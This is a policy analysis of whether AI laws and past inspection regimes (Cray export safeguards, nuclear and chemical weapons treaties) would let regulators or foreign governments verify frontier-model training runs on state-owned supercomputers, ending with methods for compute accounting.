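El Capitan could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eleven weeks if the US Energy Department used it for nothing else. Under the laws in force in December 2026, the department would probably not have to tell any regulator. Several governments make the developers of very large models report or publish information, but most of these rules leave out all or part of the state. Governments have said little in public about letting foreigners check their computers.

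### European rules and the purpose of a model

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will be reached, and must document how much compute it used. The threshold is a tenth of the one in American laws. Each of the six public machines counted earlier could reach it in about nine weeks or less, and JUPITER in two. Training the larger Apertus model took about two thirds of the threshold.

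Public bodies can have these duties too, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies. If the German research ministry trained a model above the threshold on JUPITER and put it on the market, even free of charge, it would have to notify the Commission. But if it trained the model only for its own staff, it might never put it on the market, and most of the duties would then not apply.

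The exclusion for security is broader. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and *Recital 24*, part of the explanatory text, confirms that this applies to both public and private bodies. The Act therefore does not cover a company that trains a model only for an army, but it does cover a public laboratory that releases a chatbot.

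The exclusion's word "exclusively" means that a model with both military and civilian uses is still covered. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which includes ordinary policing, and that other laws may narrow the exception. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a member state can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. These limits would matter for a police model but would give the Commission little help with a model that a defence ministry kept on its own network.

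The EU AI Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. This exclusion protects work like the brain-image models trained on JUPITER. Apertus would not qualify, because anyone may download it and use it commercially.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI treaty that applies first to public authorities and gives states more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it in September 2024. The treaty has no compute threshold. It excludes national defence, lets each state exempt activities that protect its national security, and mostly doesn't apply to research on systems not yet in use. A state training run would fall under at least one of these exceptions until the model was ready.

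### California, New York and federal laboratories

Both American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a developer to be a "person". It defines a person through a list of companies, partnerships and other private bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a government agency is almost certainly exempt.

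New York also exempts academic research at its universities and everything done by Empire AI, a computing programme for researchers. New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) describes the programme's facility in Buffalo as state-owned, with a not-for-profit corporation to build and manage it. That corporation could have counted as a "person" under the law, so New York seems to have exempted Empire AI by name to keep the state's own machine out of it.

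California has no such exemption for universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But *California SB 53* (2025) also applies to a "person" and does not define the word in its list of definitions. American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government unless a law indicates otherwise. In 2006, for example, California's Supreme Court ruled that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's false claims law.

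El Capitan is in California, but the state would have trouble regulating it even with a clearer definition. Under the US Constitution, a state can't regulate federal operations unless Congress clearly allows it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1976, when Kentucky tried to make federal installations get state permits for air pollution. States can apply some neutral laws to federal contractors, though, so California might argue that the private company that runs Livermore had trained the model.

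Even if California won that argument, it would gain little. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer must publish its main report only when it makes a model available to others, so it would not have to publish one for a secret model. It is also unclear whether the Energy Department's payments to a laboratory contractor count as revenue. New York's law has the same federal exclusion, and its fines apply only to developers above the revenue limit.

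By contrast, New York would treat a state-controlled firm such as G42 or HUMAIN as a company. If it earned enough, it would have to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model there. This requirement is the closest that either state comes to a licence. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, so a sovereign wealth fund with a stake that large would appear in the statement. A publicly traded developer need only name owners of 50% or more.

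Neither state's law is likely to cover a laboratory that further trains a company's finished model. Both laws add the original model's compute to the new version's total, but a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A laboratory that used 10^24 FLOP to improve an OpenAI model would probably not be covered.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must annually recommend updates to the state's definitions and consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered. That question would also matter for an international licence.

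### The revoked federal rule on large clusters

Besides its rules on AI models, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its chips were at one site, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

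That is about 51,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 101,000 at 16-bit. For El Capitan, the dense 8-bit speed is:

45,000 chips × 1,961 trillion = 8.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s

El Capitan would therefore have been 12% below the limit. With sparsity, its speed would have been well above the limit, and at 16 bits it would have been less than half the limit. The order did not specify which figure to use. Solstice would exceed the limit at any of these precisions.

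The order covered companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities", which could describe a national laboratory. But it relied on the 1950 Defense Production Act, whose definition of "person" includes state and local governments and does not mention federal agencies. A state university would probably have had to report a large cluster. The Energy Department probably would not, though the White House could ask it directly.

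In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before they became final. Foreign governments would not have seen the reports anyway. Still, a register of large machines is a sensible first step towards checking them, because an inspector has to know that a machine exists before asking how its owner uses it.

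### The 2026 proposals in Congress

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This wording is broader than New York's and could include a laboratory that sells computing time to companies, although a court might decide that Congress did not mean to include federal bodies.

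The bill's main duties depend on money as well as compute. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, whose safety measures would need an outside assessment, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The Energy Department could spend that much, but money from Congress is not revenue in the ordinary sense. The bill also repeats the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The regulator could raise the compute threshold but would have no matching power to lower it, so public machines might fall below it over time.

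Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals. The second, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A laboratory that kept its model on a classified network might never need that approval, depending on how the final law defines a release.

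The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to limiting training. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, a government testing centre, hold companies to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one of those inputs. The Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors refer to "frontier labs" and companies, but not to government developers, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

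All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Even if one of them applied to a national laboratory, the regulator and the laboratory would both answer to the president, so the regulator could not stop a training run that the president wanted.

### Covered, exempt or unclear

The table shows how each text would probably treat a public body that trained a model above the relevant threshold. It includes China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which apply to services for the public and exclude research institutions and companies that don't offer such services.

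| Law or proposal | Civilian model that a public body releases | Model for military or secret use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, unless solely for research | Exempt |
| Council of Europe treaty | Covered, with no compute threshold | Exempt |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear; federal bodies probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| New York's RAISE Act | Exempt | Exempt |
| US order of 2023 (revoked), cluster reports | State and local bodies covered; federal bodies probably exempt | The same |
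| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Unclear | Unclear |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts (proposed) | Unclear | Unclear |
| China's generative AI rules | Probably covered if the public can use it | Exempt |

Even where these laws cover a public body, nobody would routinely inspect its supercomputer. The EU can ask for a developer's compute figures and evaluate the finished model. California and New York don't require developers to publish how much compute they used in total. None of these texts gives another country's government a right to see job records or electricity readings.

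The exemptions also differ in that New York's depends on who the developer is, while the EU's depends on what the model is for. An international licence that used New York's definition of a developer would leave out every machine that a government ran itself, including civilian ones such as Frontier. A licence that followed the EU's approach would cover Frontier, but it would leave out El Capitan as long as the department used it only for weapons work.

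### What governments have said about international oversight

The United States has been the most openly opposed to international oversight of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The administration therefore did not oppose international verification in general, but it proposed AI only as a tool for it.

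Since then, Washington has become stricter with its own companies. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. They also say MONITOR's approval requirement would, in effect, formalize what the administration already does. This makes a domestic check on companies more likely, but it isn't evidence that Washington would open a national laboratory to foreigners.

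China favours international institutions but also stresses sovereignty. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it called for AI that people can review, supervise and trace, and for respect for each country's sovereignty. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) reports that 29 countries, most of them from the Global South, signed its founding accord in Shanghai a year later. China has promoted the organisation mainly as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, neither of which requires members to let inspectors into their computing centres. The countries that build the largest models outside China would also have to join before the organisation could check much.

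The EU showed its support for binding international rules by signing the Council of Europe treaty, but it can't make offers on behalf of its members' armed forces because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. EuroHPC JU could agree to a check on JUPITER, which it owns, while France would decide whether to allow one on a French military machine.

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where the United States, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia signed a declaration on cooperation over AI risks. The declaration contained no inspection duties. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. That could mean it wanted firmer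 international rules, or that it wanted fewer commitments that touched its security services.

The Gulf states have been more flexible in practice because they need American chips. In November 2025, the US government approved chip sales to G42 and HUMAIN, two companies with close ties to their governments, on the condition that they meet strict security and reporting requirements. The companies thus accepted foreign monitoring of their hardware, but the monitoring was meant to stop chips from reaching other countries and did not limit what either company could train.

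In August 2025, governments at the United Nations agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance, both covering only non-military AI. None of these governments is known to have offered to let foreign inspectors check a computer it owns.

### Whether exemptions at home predict refusal abroad

A domestic regulator is about the least threatening inspector a national laboratory could have, because its staff are citizens who can get security clearances and answer to the same leaders. If lawmakers exempt the state even from domestic inspection, that may be a reason to expect them to refuse inspectors from a rival country, who might learn something about weapons research or the machine's weaknesses.

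The Council of Europe treaty strengthens this argument, because dozens of governments negotiated it together and still left out defence and let each state exclude national security. That makes it less likely that domestic laws leave out the state only because nobody thought about inspections between countries. The United Nations later also limited its new panel and dialogue to non-military AI.

Against this, a domestic exemption shows only what a state will accept when it gets nothing in return. The Energy Department learns nothing about China by reporting to California. In an international agreement, each side would get access to the other's machines in exchange for access to its own. A government deciding whether to accept would compare two sides:

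value of what it learns about others + value of the limits they accept > cost of what it reveals

Under a domestic law, a government gains almost nothing by letting its own computers be checked, so it may refuse even a check that intrudes very little. Under an international licence, it might accept a much more intrusive one. The Council of Europe treaty doesn't show whether governments would accept such checks, since it deals mainly with human rights and gave no state a way to inspect another's computers. Many of the same governments have accepted foreign inspectors at nuclear and chemical sites under other treaties.

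Some exemptions also reflect how a country divides power between levels of government and have little to do with secrecy. New York and California have no authority over federal laboratories, regardless of what the Energy Department might be willing to show. Legislatures can change such rules. In 1977, a year after Kentucky lost its case, Congress required federal sites to follow state permit rules on air pollution, but it let the president exempt a site in the "paramount interest" of the United States. An international licence might well have a similar exemption, and a secret training run would be an obvious reason to use it.

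How well reciprocal checks could work depends on whether each side would reveal about as much as it learned. That might be true for the known state machines, since those of the United States and China have similar computing power. But China would probably insist on checks at American companies as well, in case the US government commandeered their chips. The United States would then reveal far more than it learned, which would be a bad trade unless it thought limits on Chinese training were worth the difference.

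A state with few chips could instead accept checks in return for more, as G42 and HUMAIN did, but such one-sided deals may not last. Christoph, drawing on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, notes that such leverage weakens with use because the other side looks for ways around it. LineShine runs on Chinese processors, and the United States has already relaxed its chip rules for Emirati government agencies.

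The case for reciprocity is most convincing for civilian machines such as Frontier and JUPITER, because their operators already publish much of what they do and a check would reveal little new. The case is weaker for weapons machines such as El Capitan. A state that wanted to train a model in secret would choose a machine of this kind, and governments have so far excluded such machines from almost every AI agreement they have signed and AI law they have passed.

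## Inspections that states have accepted before

Governments have exempted most of their own computers from AI laws, but some have previously let foreigners inspect a computer. From the 1980s, the United States sold supercomputers abroad on condition that buyers limited who used them, kept usage records and admitted inspectors. States have gone further under treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, opening military depots and state-owned factories to inspectors.

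### What a supercomputer buyer had to sign

The American company Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and American officials soon worried that foreign buyers would use them to design weapons. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, dates the first "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" to 1984, after Japan had learned to build similar machines. Johnston thinks the plan worked until the mid- to late 1980s because supercomputers were large, rare and dependent on long-term support from their makers. This made them hard to buy or use in secret.

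The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, later published a standard text for these plans, *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The buyer promises to use the computer only for approved purposes, and never for nuclear weapons or missiles. It must record who uses the machine and keep the logs for at least two years. Its security staff must check programs and remove any that break the terms. Nobody may log in from another site or upgrade the machine without the bureau's permission. American officials can inspect at short notice, analyse the software, read the logs and check the list of users.

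The bureau could choose from up to 36 conditions. Some, such as daily log reviews and quarterly audits by an independent consultant, were stricter than the standard text, according to *High Performance Computers*, part of the House Select Committee's investigation into China's acquisition of American technology. But most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate.

Checking a training licence would require little more than the standard plan. Two years of accurate logs would cover a whole run of 10^26 FLOP on any machine that could finish one within six months, and the ban on upgrades would keep the machine's speed at a known level. Some governments have therefore already signed roughly the right terms, although for machines they wanted to buy.

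### The Crays in India, China and Hong Kong

In an early case, India wanted a two-processor Cray but settled for a less powerful one in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* that the machine went to a weather centre in New Delhi and remained under direct American security until 1994.

The restrictions had some effect. Indian scientists who wanted to use the Cray for urgent calculations on combat aircraft and missiles were turned away, according to an Indian newspaper report cited in Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993). Cray officials had reason to stress the story because they were using it to argue for more sales. But the complaint came from the Indian side, which makes it more convincing evidence that the restrictions worked than a clause in a contract.

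A second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, collapsed in December 1992 after two years of argument in Washington over safeguards. By then India had spent $10 million, the price of the Cray, developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which it could use in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission. India later refused to let American Energy Department officials test a Param's speed.

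In November 1993 the United States decided to allow the sale of an $8 million supercomputer to China, as Whitaker reported in The Independent. This was probably the Cray for Beijing's national weather centre that American intelligence analysts discussed the following year. The Office of Scientific and Weapons Research's *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research* (1994) reported that work related to nuclear weapons had been done on a Chinese-built computer at the same centre. The analysts thought that weapons scientists were most likely testing software there before their own machine arrived. According to the report, if a Cray were diverted to such work, the safeguards "could detect but not prevent" it.

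Detecting an unlicensed run early might be enough to enforce a training licence. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take El Capitan about 75 days at 16-bit precision, so an inspector who read the logs every month would find it before it ended. Solstice, the planned machine at Argonne, would finish the same run in one to two weeks, depending on which chips it gets, so a monthly check could come too late.

Hong Kong accepted some of the tightest physical controls when its weather observatory bought a Cray in about 1999. The machine stood behind a glass wall under 24-hour camera surveillance, and only a few staff with security clearance could use it. A senior forecaster told Tech Monitor that he could see the computer but not touch it.

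The United States sometimes dropped the checks when a buyer would not accept them. American officials voted against selling a Cray to a secret Israeli military site because they would not be able to enter it, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. Washington then raised the threshold for requiring a safeguard plan to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second and approved the sale, though the site was still closed to American officials. A single H100's 64-bit speed is nearly 10,000 times that threshold.

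### How often anyone checked

Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), found in *Export Controls* (1998) that officials rarely used the powers in these plans. Commerce Department officials said they no longer read computer logs, had never made a short-notice visit and did no remote monitoring. Their ordinary visits established only that a computer was where it should be. Experts at the Energy Department's laboratories said it was easy to hide what a computer was doing, and the visiting officials had no special training in computers. A specialist could find out from the machine's internal data, but this would be expensive and intrusive.

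Congress had by then ordered the department to visit every fast computer that American companies sold to about 50 countries of concern. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the results for the first year:

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 |
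| Others | 27 | 7 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

All 104 completed checks were favourable. Another, still unfinished, found that two computers might have gone to a military user.

Most of the gaps outside China came from slow scheduling. The department had already planned visits for all six of the unchecked computers in Saudi Arabia and for seven of the nine in the UAE. China objected to visits on grounds of sovereignty and allowed none until June 1998. Even then, according to the House Select Committee, it treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that its own ministry carry out any check and allowed none more than six months after a computer arrived. A Commerce Department official said an American attaché attended the checks. China also objected to publishing the agreement.

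American allies were protective too. Britain, Germany and France carried out these checks themselves and sent Washington the results, rather than letting American officials do them. An international licence could use the same arrangement between close partners, but rivals would have to trust each other's reports.

These reviews show only that many governments will let a foreign official confirm that a computer is in the right building. American officials had stopped asking to read the logs, so nobody knows how many governments would have agreed.

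### AI chips in the Gulf

The terms for exporting AI chips to the Gulf involve the same bargain. G42 and HUMAIN had to accept security and reporting requirements before they were each approved, in November 2025, for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. Microsoft said that month that it had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, or about 19,000 H100e, to its UAE data centres.

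The Commerce Department has described the conditions for G42 and HUMAIN only in general terms, and American law treats information about individual licences as confidential. Other evidence has to fill the gap:

- **Who may inspect.** The department sends export control officers to visit foreign buyers. It also created a scheme in 2024 that gives approved data centres easier access to chips in return for on-site reviews by American officials.
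- **What companies report.** An application to export AI chips must include a purchase order and the chips' total processing performance, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*. Later reports probably cover the chips' location and the customers who use them, since the main aim is to keep both out of China's reach.
- **What the public sees.** Company announcements give the approximate number of chips, but no inspection reports or usage records.

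The US government would therefore know roughly how much computing power a site has, which is the starting point for any check on training. There is no public sign that it collects data on the size of training runs. Companies do part of the monitoring themselves. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's guide *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), data centres must maintain American security "guardrails" in exchange for access to controlled technology.

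Governments do not always carry out the inspections they have a right to make. In an older scheme for trusted buyers, companies agreed to on-site reviews, but the US Commerce Department had no agreement with China on how to carry them out, according to eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program*. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), by the department's Office of Inspector General, examined 642 checks on goods of all kinds sent to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports. Of those checks, 99 were still open, including 23 that officials had never carried out, and managers learned of this only from the audit.

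The Gulf should be easier to cover with inspections, because one building can hold tens of thousands of chips and both governments want more of them. But Emirati government agencies no longer need a licence for advanced chips, so the Commerce Department can't use licensing to set individual terms for a ministry's machine, which is the kind that matters most here.

### Three kinds of nuclear agreement

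The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors' access depends on the type of agreement each state has with the agency.

| Agreement | States | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | More than 180 states without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Voluntary offer | United States, Russia, China, France, Britain | Sites that the IAEA picks from the state's own list |
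| Item-specific | India, Pakistan, Israel | Particular plants, fuel or equipment |

Under a comprehensive agreement, the state first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA design information for each plant. The plant records everything that enters or leaves, and the state sends regular reports. Inspectors then compare the books with what they find. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. At each stocktaking they calculate:

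material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Small differences are normal because measurements are imperfect. Inspectors look for losses on the scale of 8 kilograms of plutonium, about what a first bomb might need. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

Chips would fit the same formula, since inspectors can count them and a missing chip must have gone somewhere. The formula fits the use of chips less well, because a finished calculation leaves nothing physical to measure. Inspectors would also need a record of chip-hours.

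The method also works only at places inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting for years. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol, which over 140 states have brought into force. It requires states to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice.

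The nuclear-armed states had no duty to accept IAEA inspections, but they agreed to some through voluntary offers. Under a voluntary offer, the government lists civilian sites, the IAEA selects a few to inspect, and the government can take a site off the list. The American list has included a few hundred sites, but the IAEA has regularly inspected only a handful, because it learns little from checking a civilian reactor in a country that already has thousands of warheads. A voluntary offer for computers might include Frontier, which is used for civilian science, and leave out El Capitan, which is used for nuclear weapons work.

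Even a comprehensive agreement has a gap for military work. The underlying treaty bans nuclear weapons but permits nuclear-powered submarines, so paragraph 14 of the standard text lets a state remove material from safeguards for a permitted military use. The state must tell the IAEA, promise not to make weapons with the material and agree on how long the exemption will last. It must also report the material's total quantity and composition, but need not reveal anything secret about the submarine. No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia announced plans for nuclear-powered submarines in 2021.

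A similar clause for computing would let Germany and its partners withdraw half of JUPITER for defence work. Other governments would learn the number of chips and the dates, but not what the chips did. They could still calculate the most training the chips could have done, which is more than they could learn about a secret machine today. But if the exemption lasted more than a few months, an inspector could not rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP.

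### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no exemption for military use. It bans chemical weapons completely for its 193 members, and its duties cover army depots, state factories and private companies' plants. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. In a normal year the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects about 240 industrial sites, usually with two to five days' notice. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with its equipment and sometimes take samples. They also watched states destroy their declared weapons at military sites. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2023, after years of OPCW inspections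 at its army depots. This is the best evidence that a powerful state will admit international inspectors to secret military property, although the United States had already decided to give up the weapons stored there.

The convention also allows a challenge inspection, in which one member can demand a check of almost any site in another:

1. The accusing state names the site and describes its suspicion.
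2. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to block the request, which takes a three-quarters majority.
3. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and record the vehicles that leave.
4. The two sides negotiate access, and the host must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

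The negotiation in the fourth step is over managed access, a set of rules that lets the host protect secrets while inspectors answer an agreed question. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. Inspectors may see only a random sample of rooms, which they choose. A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

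The convention allows a host to log off its computers during an inspection. A chemical inspector can work without them, but a compute inspector would need to examine them. The time limits would also need to be shorter, because a host could have five days between the first notice and the inspectors' first look inside, which is long enough to alter logs. Cleaning a chemical plant in that time is harder because traces remain in pipes and soil.

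The challenge inspection is the most demanding inspection right that governments have agreed to, but it is untested. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, even though members repeatedly accused one another of breaking it. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may reveal how it got its information. The United States' 1998 implementing law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

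Managed access has worked elsewhere. In 2004 Brazil would not let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its uranium enrichment plant in Resende, because it wanted to protect their design. The two sides agreed that Brazil could keep the machines covered while inspectors examined the pipes and connections and measured the uranium. A training licence would need a similar arrangement, in which inspectors measure how much computing a machine did without seeing the code or data. The Brazilian case doesn't show whether the technical tools for that exist.

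### Why a state that already has the chips might agree

The cases differ most in what the host got in return.

| Case | Who checked | What they saw | What the host withheld | What the host gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray in New Delhi | American security staff | Access to the machine | Its other computers | A supercomputer |
| Computers in China after 1998 | Chinese ministry, with an American attaché | Location of a few machines | How it used them | Continued imports |
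| AI chips in the Gulf | US Commerce Department and the companies | Probably chips and customers | Not disclosed | Advanced chips |
| Comprehensive nuclear agreement | IAEA | All declared civilian material | Commercial secrets, permitted military uses | Nuclear trade, and checks on its neighbours |
| Voluntary nuclear offer | IAEA | A few civilian sites | The weapons programme | Wider support for the treaty |
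| Chemical weapons | OPCW | Declared plants and stockpiles | Unrelated secrets | Chemical trade, and the same duties for rivals |

In the first three cases, the host wanted hardware that the United States could refuse to sell. El Capitan's owner already has its chips and LineShine's processors are Chinese, so offering hardware in return for inspection would not work for either machine. A buyer's attitude can also change quickly. India accepted American security around an imported Cray but refused even a speed test on an Indian-built Param.

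By August 1985, the United States had asked Japan to keep Soviet-bloc and other restricted nationals off exported supercomputers. US officials met that month to decide whether the same rule should apply to their own government's machines, according to the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985). Nearly all the agencies agreed that it should, but the Energy Department, which ran the weapons laboratories, and the White House science office asked for more time. The rule would only have limited who could use the machines, a much smaller concession than admitting a Japanese inspector. The reason for including government machines, according to a planning paper, was that Japan and West Germany might not keep to the arrangement if the United States exempted itself.

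In December 1967 President Johnson voluntarily offered to open American nuclear sites to international inspection, except those with direct national security significance. West Germany and Japan had feared that inspections would burden their civilian nuclear industries while American competitors escaped them. The United States made the offer to persuade other countries to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to get uranium or technology in return. A government that wanted an international training licence might open its civilian supercomputers to persuade other countries to join, but this would be weak evidence that it would open its military ones.

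For military machines, the better precedent is New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Neither side was buying anything from the other. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, where inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Both governments accepted this at some of their most secret sites because in return they could count the other side's warheads.

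The United States and Russia had similar arsenals under New START, which made the exchange fair. American and Chinese computing power is much less evenly matched once private companies are included. Missiles are also easier to count than training runs, because inspectors can see how many warheads a missile carries without knowing its history. The arrangement also depended on political relations. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

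## How a check on a government's own machine could work

Any check on a supercomputer starts with the operator's records, because nobody else knows which jobs ran on it. At an American national laboratory, the operator is a contractor, which would be reporting on the department that pays it rather than on a customer, as a cloud company would.

The report still has some value. As in nuclear inspections, the side being inspected can write the declaration, but someone else has to check it.

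### Who could check the declaration

The contractor's own auditors would have full access and, at a weapons laboratory, the necessary security clearances. They could catch a research team that used far more computing time than its allocation. But other governments would have little reason to believe what they reported about a run that the department had ordered.

A hardware vendor or leasing company would be somewhat more independent, though either would still want the government's next order. A vendor knows how many chips it delivered, so it can help confirm the size of a machine without seeing the jobs it runs. A leasing company could demand regular usage figures. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a vendor might collude with a user from the same country. Nvidia, an American company, is therefore a more independent witness for JUPITER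 than AMD is for El Capitan.

A foreign or international inspector would be the most independent but would start with the least information. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, assumes a worst case in which the operator is helping its government hide a violation and the inspectors are trying to steal secrets. A check that worked under those conditions would not depend on the contractor's honesty, but it would need measurements that the contractor could not easily alter.

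### What inspectors would need to know

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan for checking training runs through the chips they run on. Chips would log traces of their work, developers would keep records that explain those traces, and governments would track who owned each chip.

Baker and colleagues later divided the task into four questions. Are the declared uses of the chips accurate? Do those uses follow the rules? Do the declarations cover all use of known data centres? Are there hidden data centres? For a licence that limits only the size of a run, the second question is simple arithmetic. The other three are harder, and the check is only about as reliable as the weakest of the four answers.

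*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 methods are to practical use. The ratings below for power readings and self-reporting chips are Ansari's.

| Method | What it would show | Stage in late 2026 | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The most a machine could do | Mostly ordinary inspection work | Size and location of the machine |
| Scheduler logs | Chip-hours for each project | Operators already keep them | Project names, job sizes and dates |
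| Power readings | When the chips are busy | Usable for rough estimates | Timing of heavy use |
| Network readings | Data moving between chips or leaving the site | Prototypes | The data, unless only coded fingerprints leave |
| Signed records and re-running | Whether a declared training run is genuine | Research prototypes | Model, data and code, unless a sealed computer does the work |
| Self-reporting chips | Operations performed, or traces of a model | Needs years of development | Possibly only a total |
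| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about a run | Usable now, but of uncertain value | Anything the staff know |

### Counting chips and hours

Inspectors would compare the operator's list of chips with the vendor's delivery records, then check the serial numbers on a random sample. Shavit also proposed registering each advanced chip from the factory onwards. That looked practical in 2023 because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make such chips.

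An inventory covers only the machines that inspectors know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another version of Cankaya's draft, leaves undeclared data centres out of its scope but calls them "a very important, upstream problem".

For a known machine, the scheduler's logs show where the chip-hours went. Baker and colleagues call the next step compute accounting. If inspectors can confirm what nearly all the chip-hours did, too few remain for a large secret run. One version of the test estimates how many chip-hours a declared training run should have needed:

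chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × best realistic utilisation)

Many public projects would do badly on this test. At 35% utilisation, the formula accounts for only about 80,000 of the 574,564 GPU hours that the French model Lucie used, probably because its training was inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest giving operators technical help to reach higher utilisation, which would reduce such false alarms.

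### Telling training from simulation

A commercial AI data centre runs mostly AI, but a public supercomputer also runs climate models and other simulations on the same chips, which makes several of the methods less reliable. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulation, according to Ansari, and no published study measures how often they would cause false alarms. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish the two on the chip itself, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring until someone found one.

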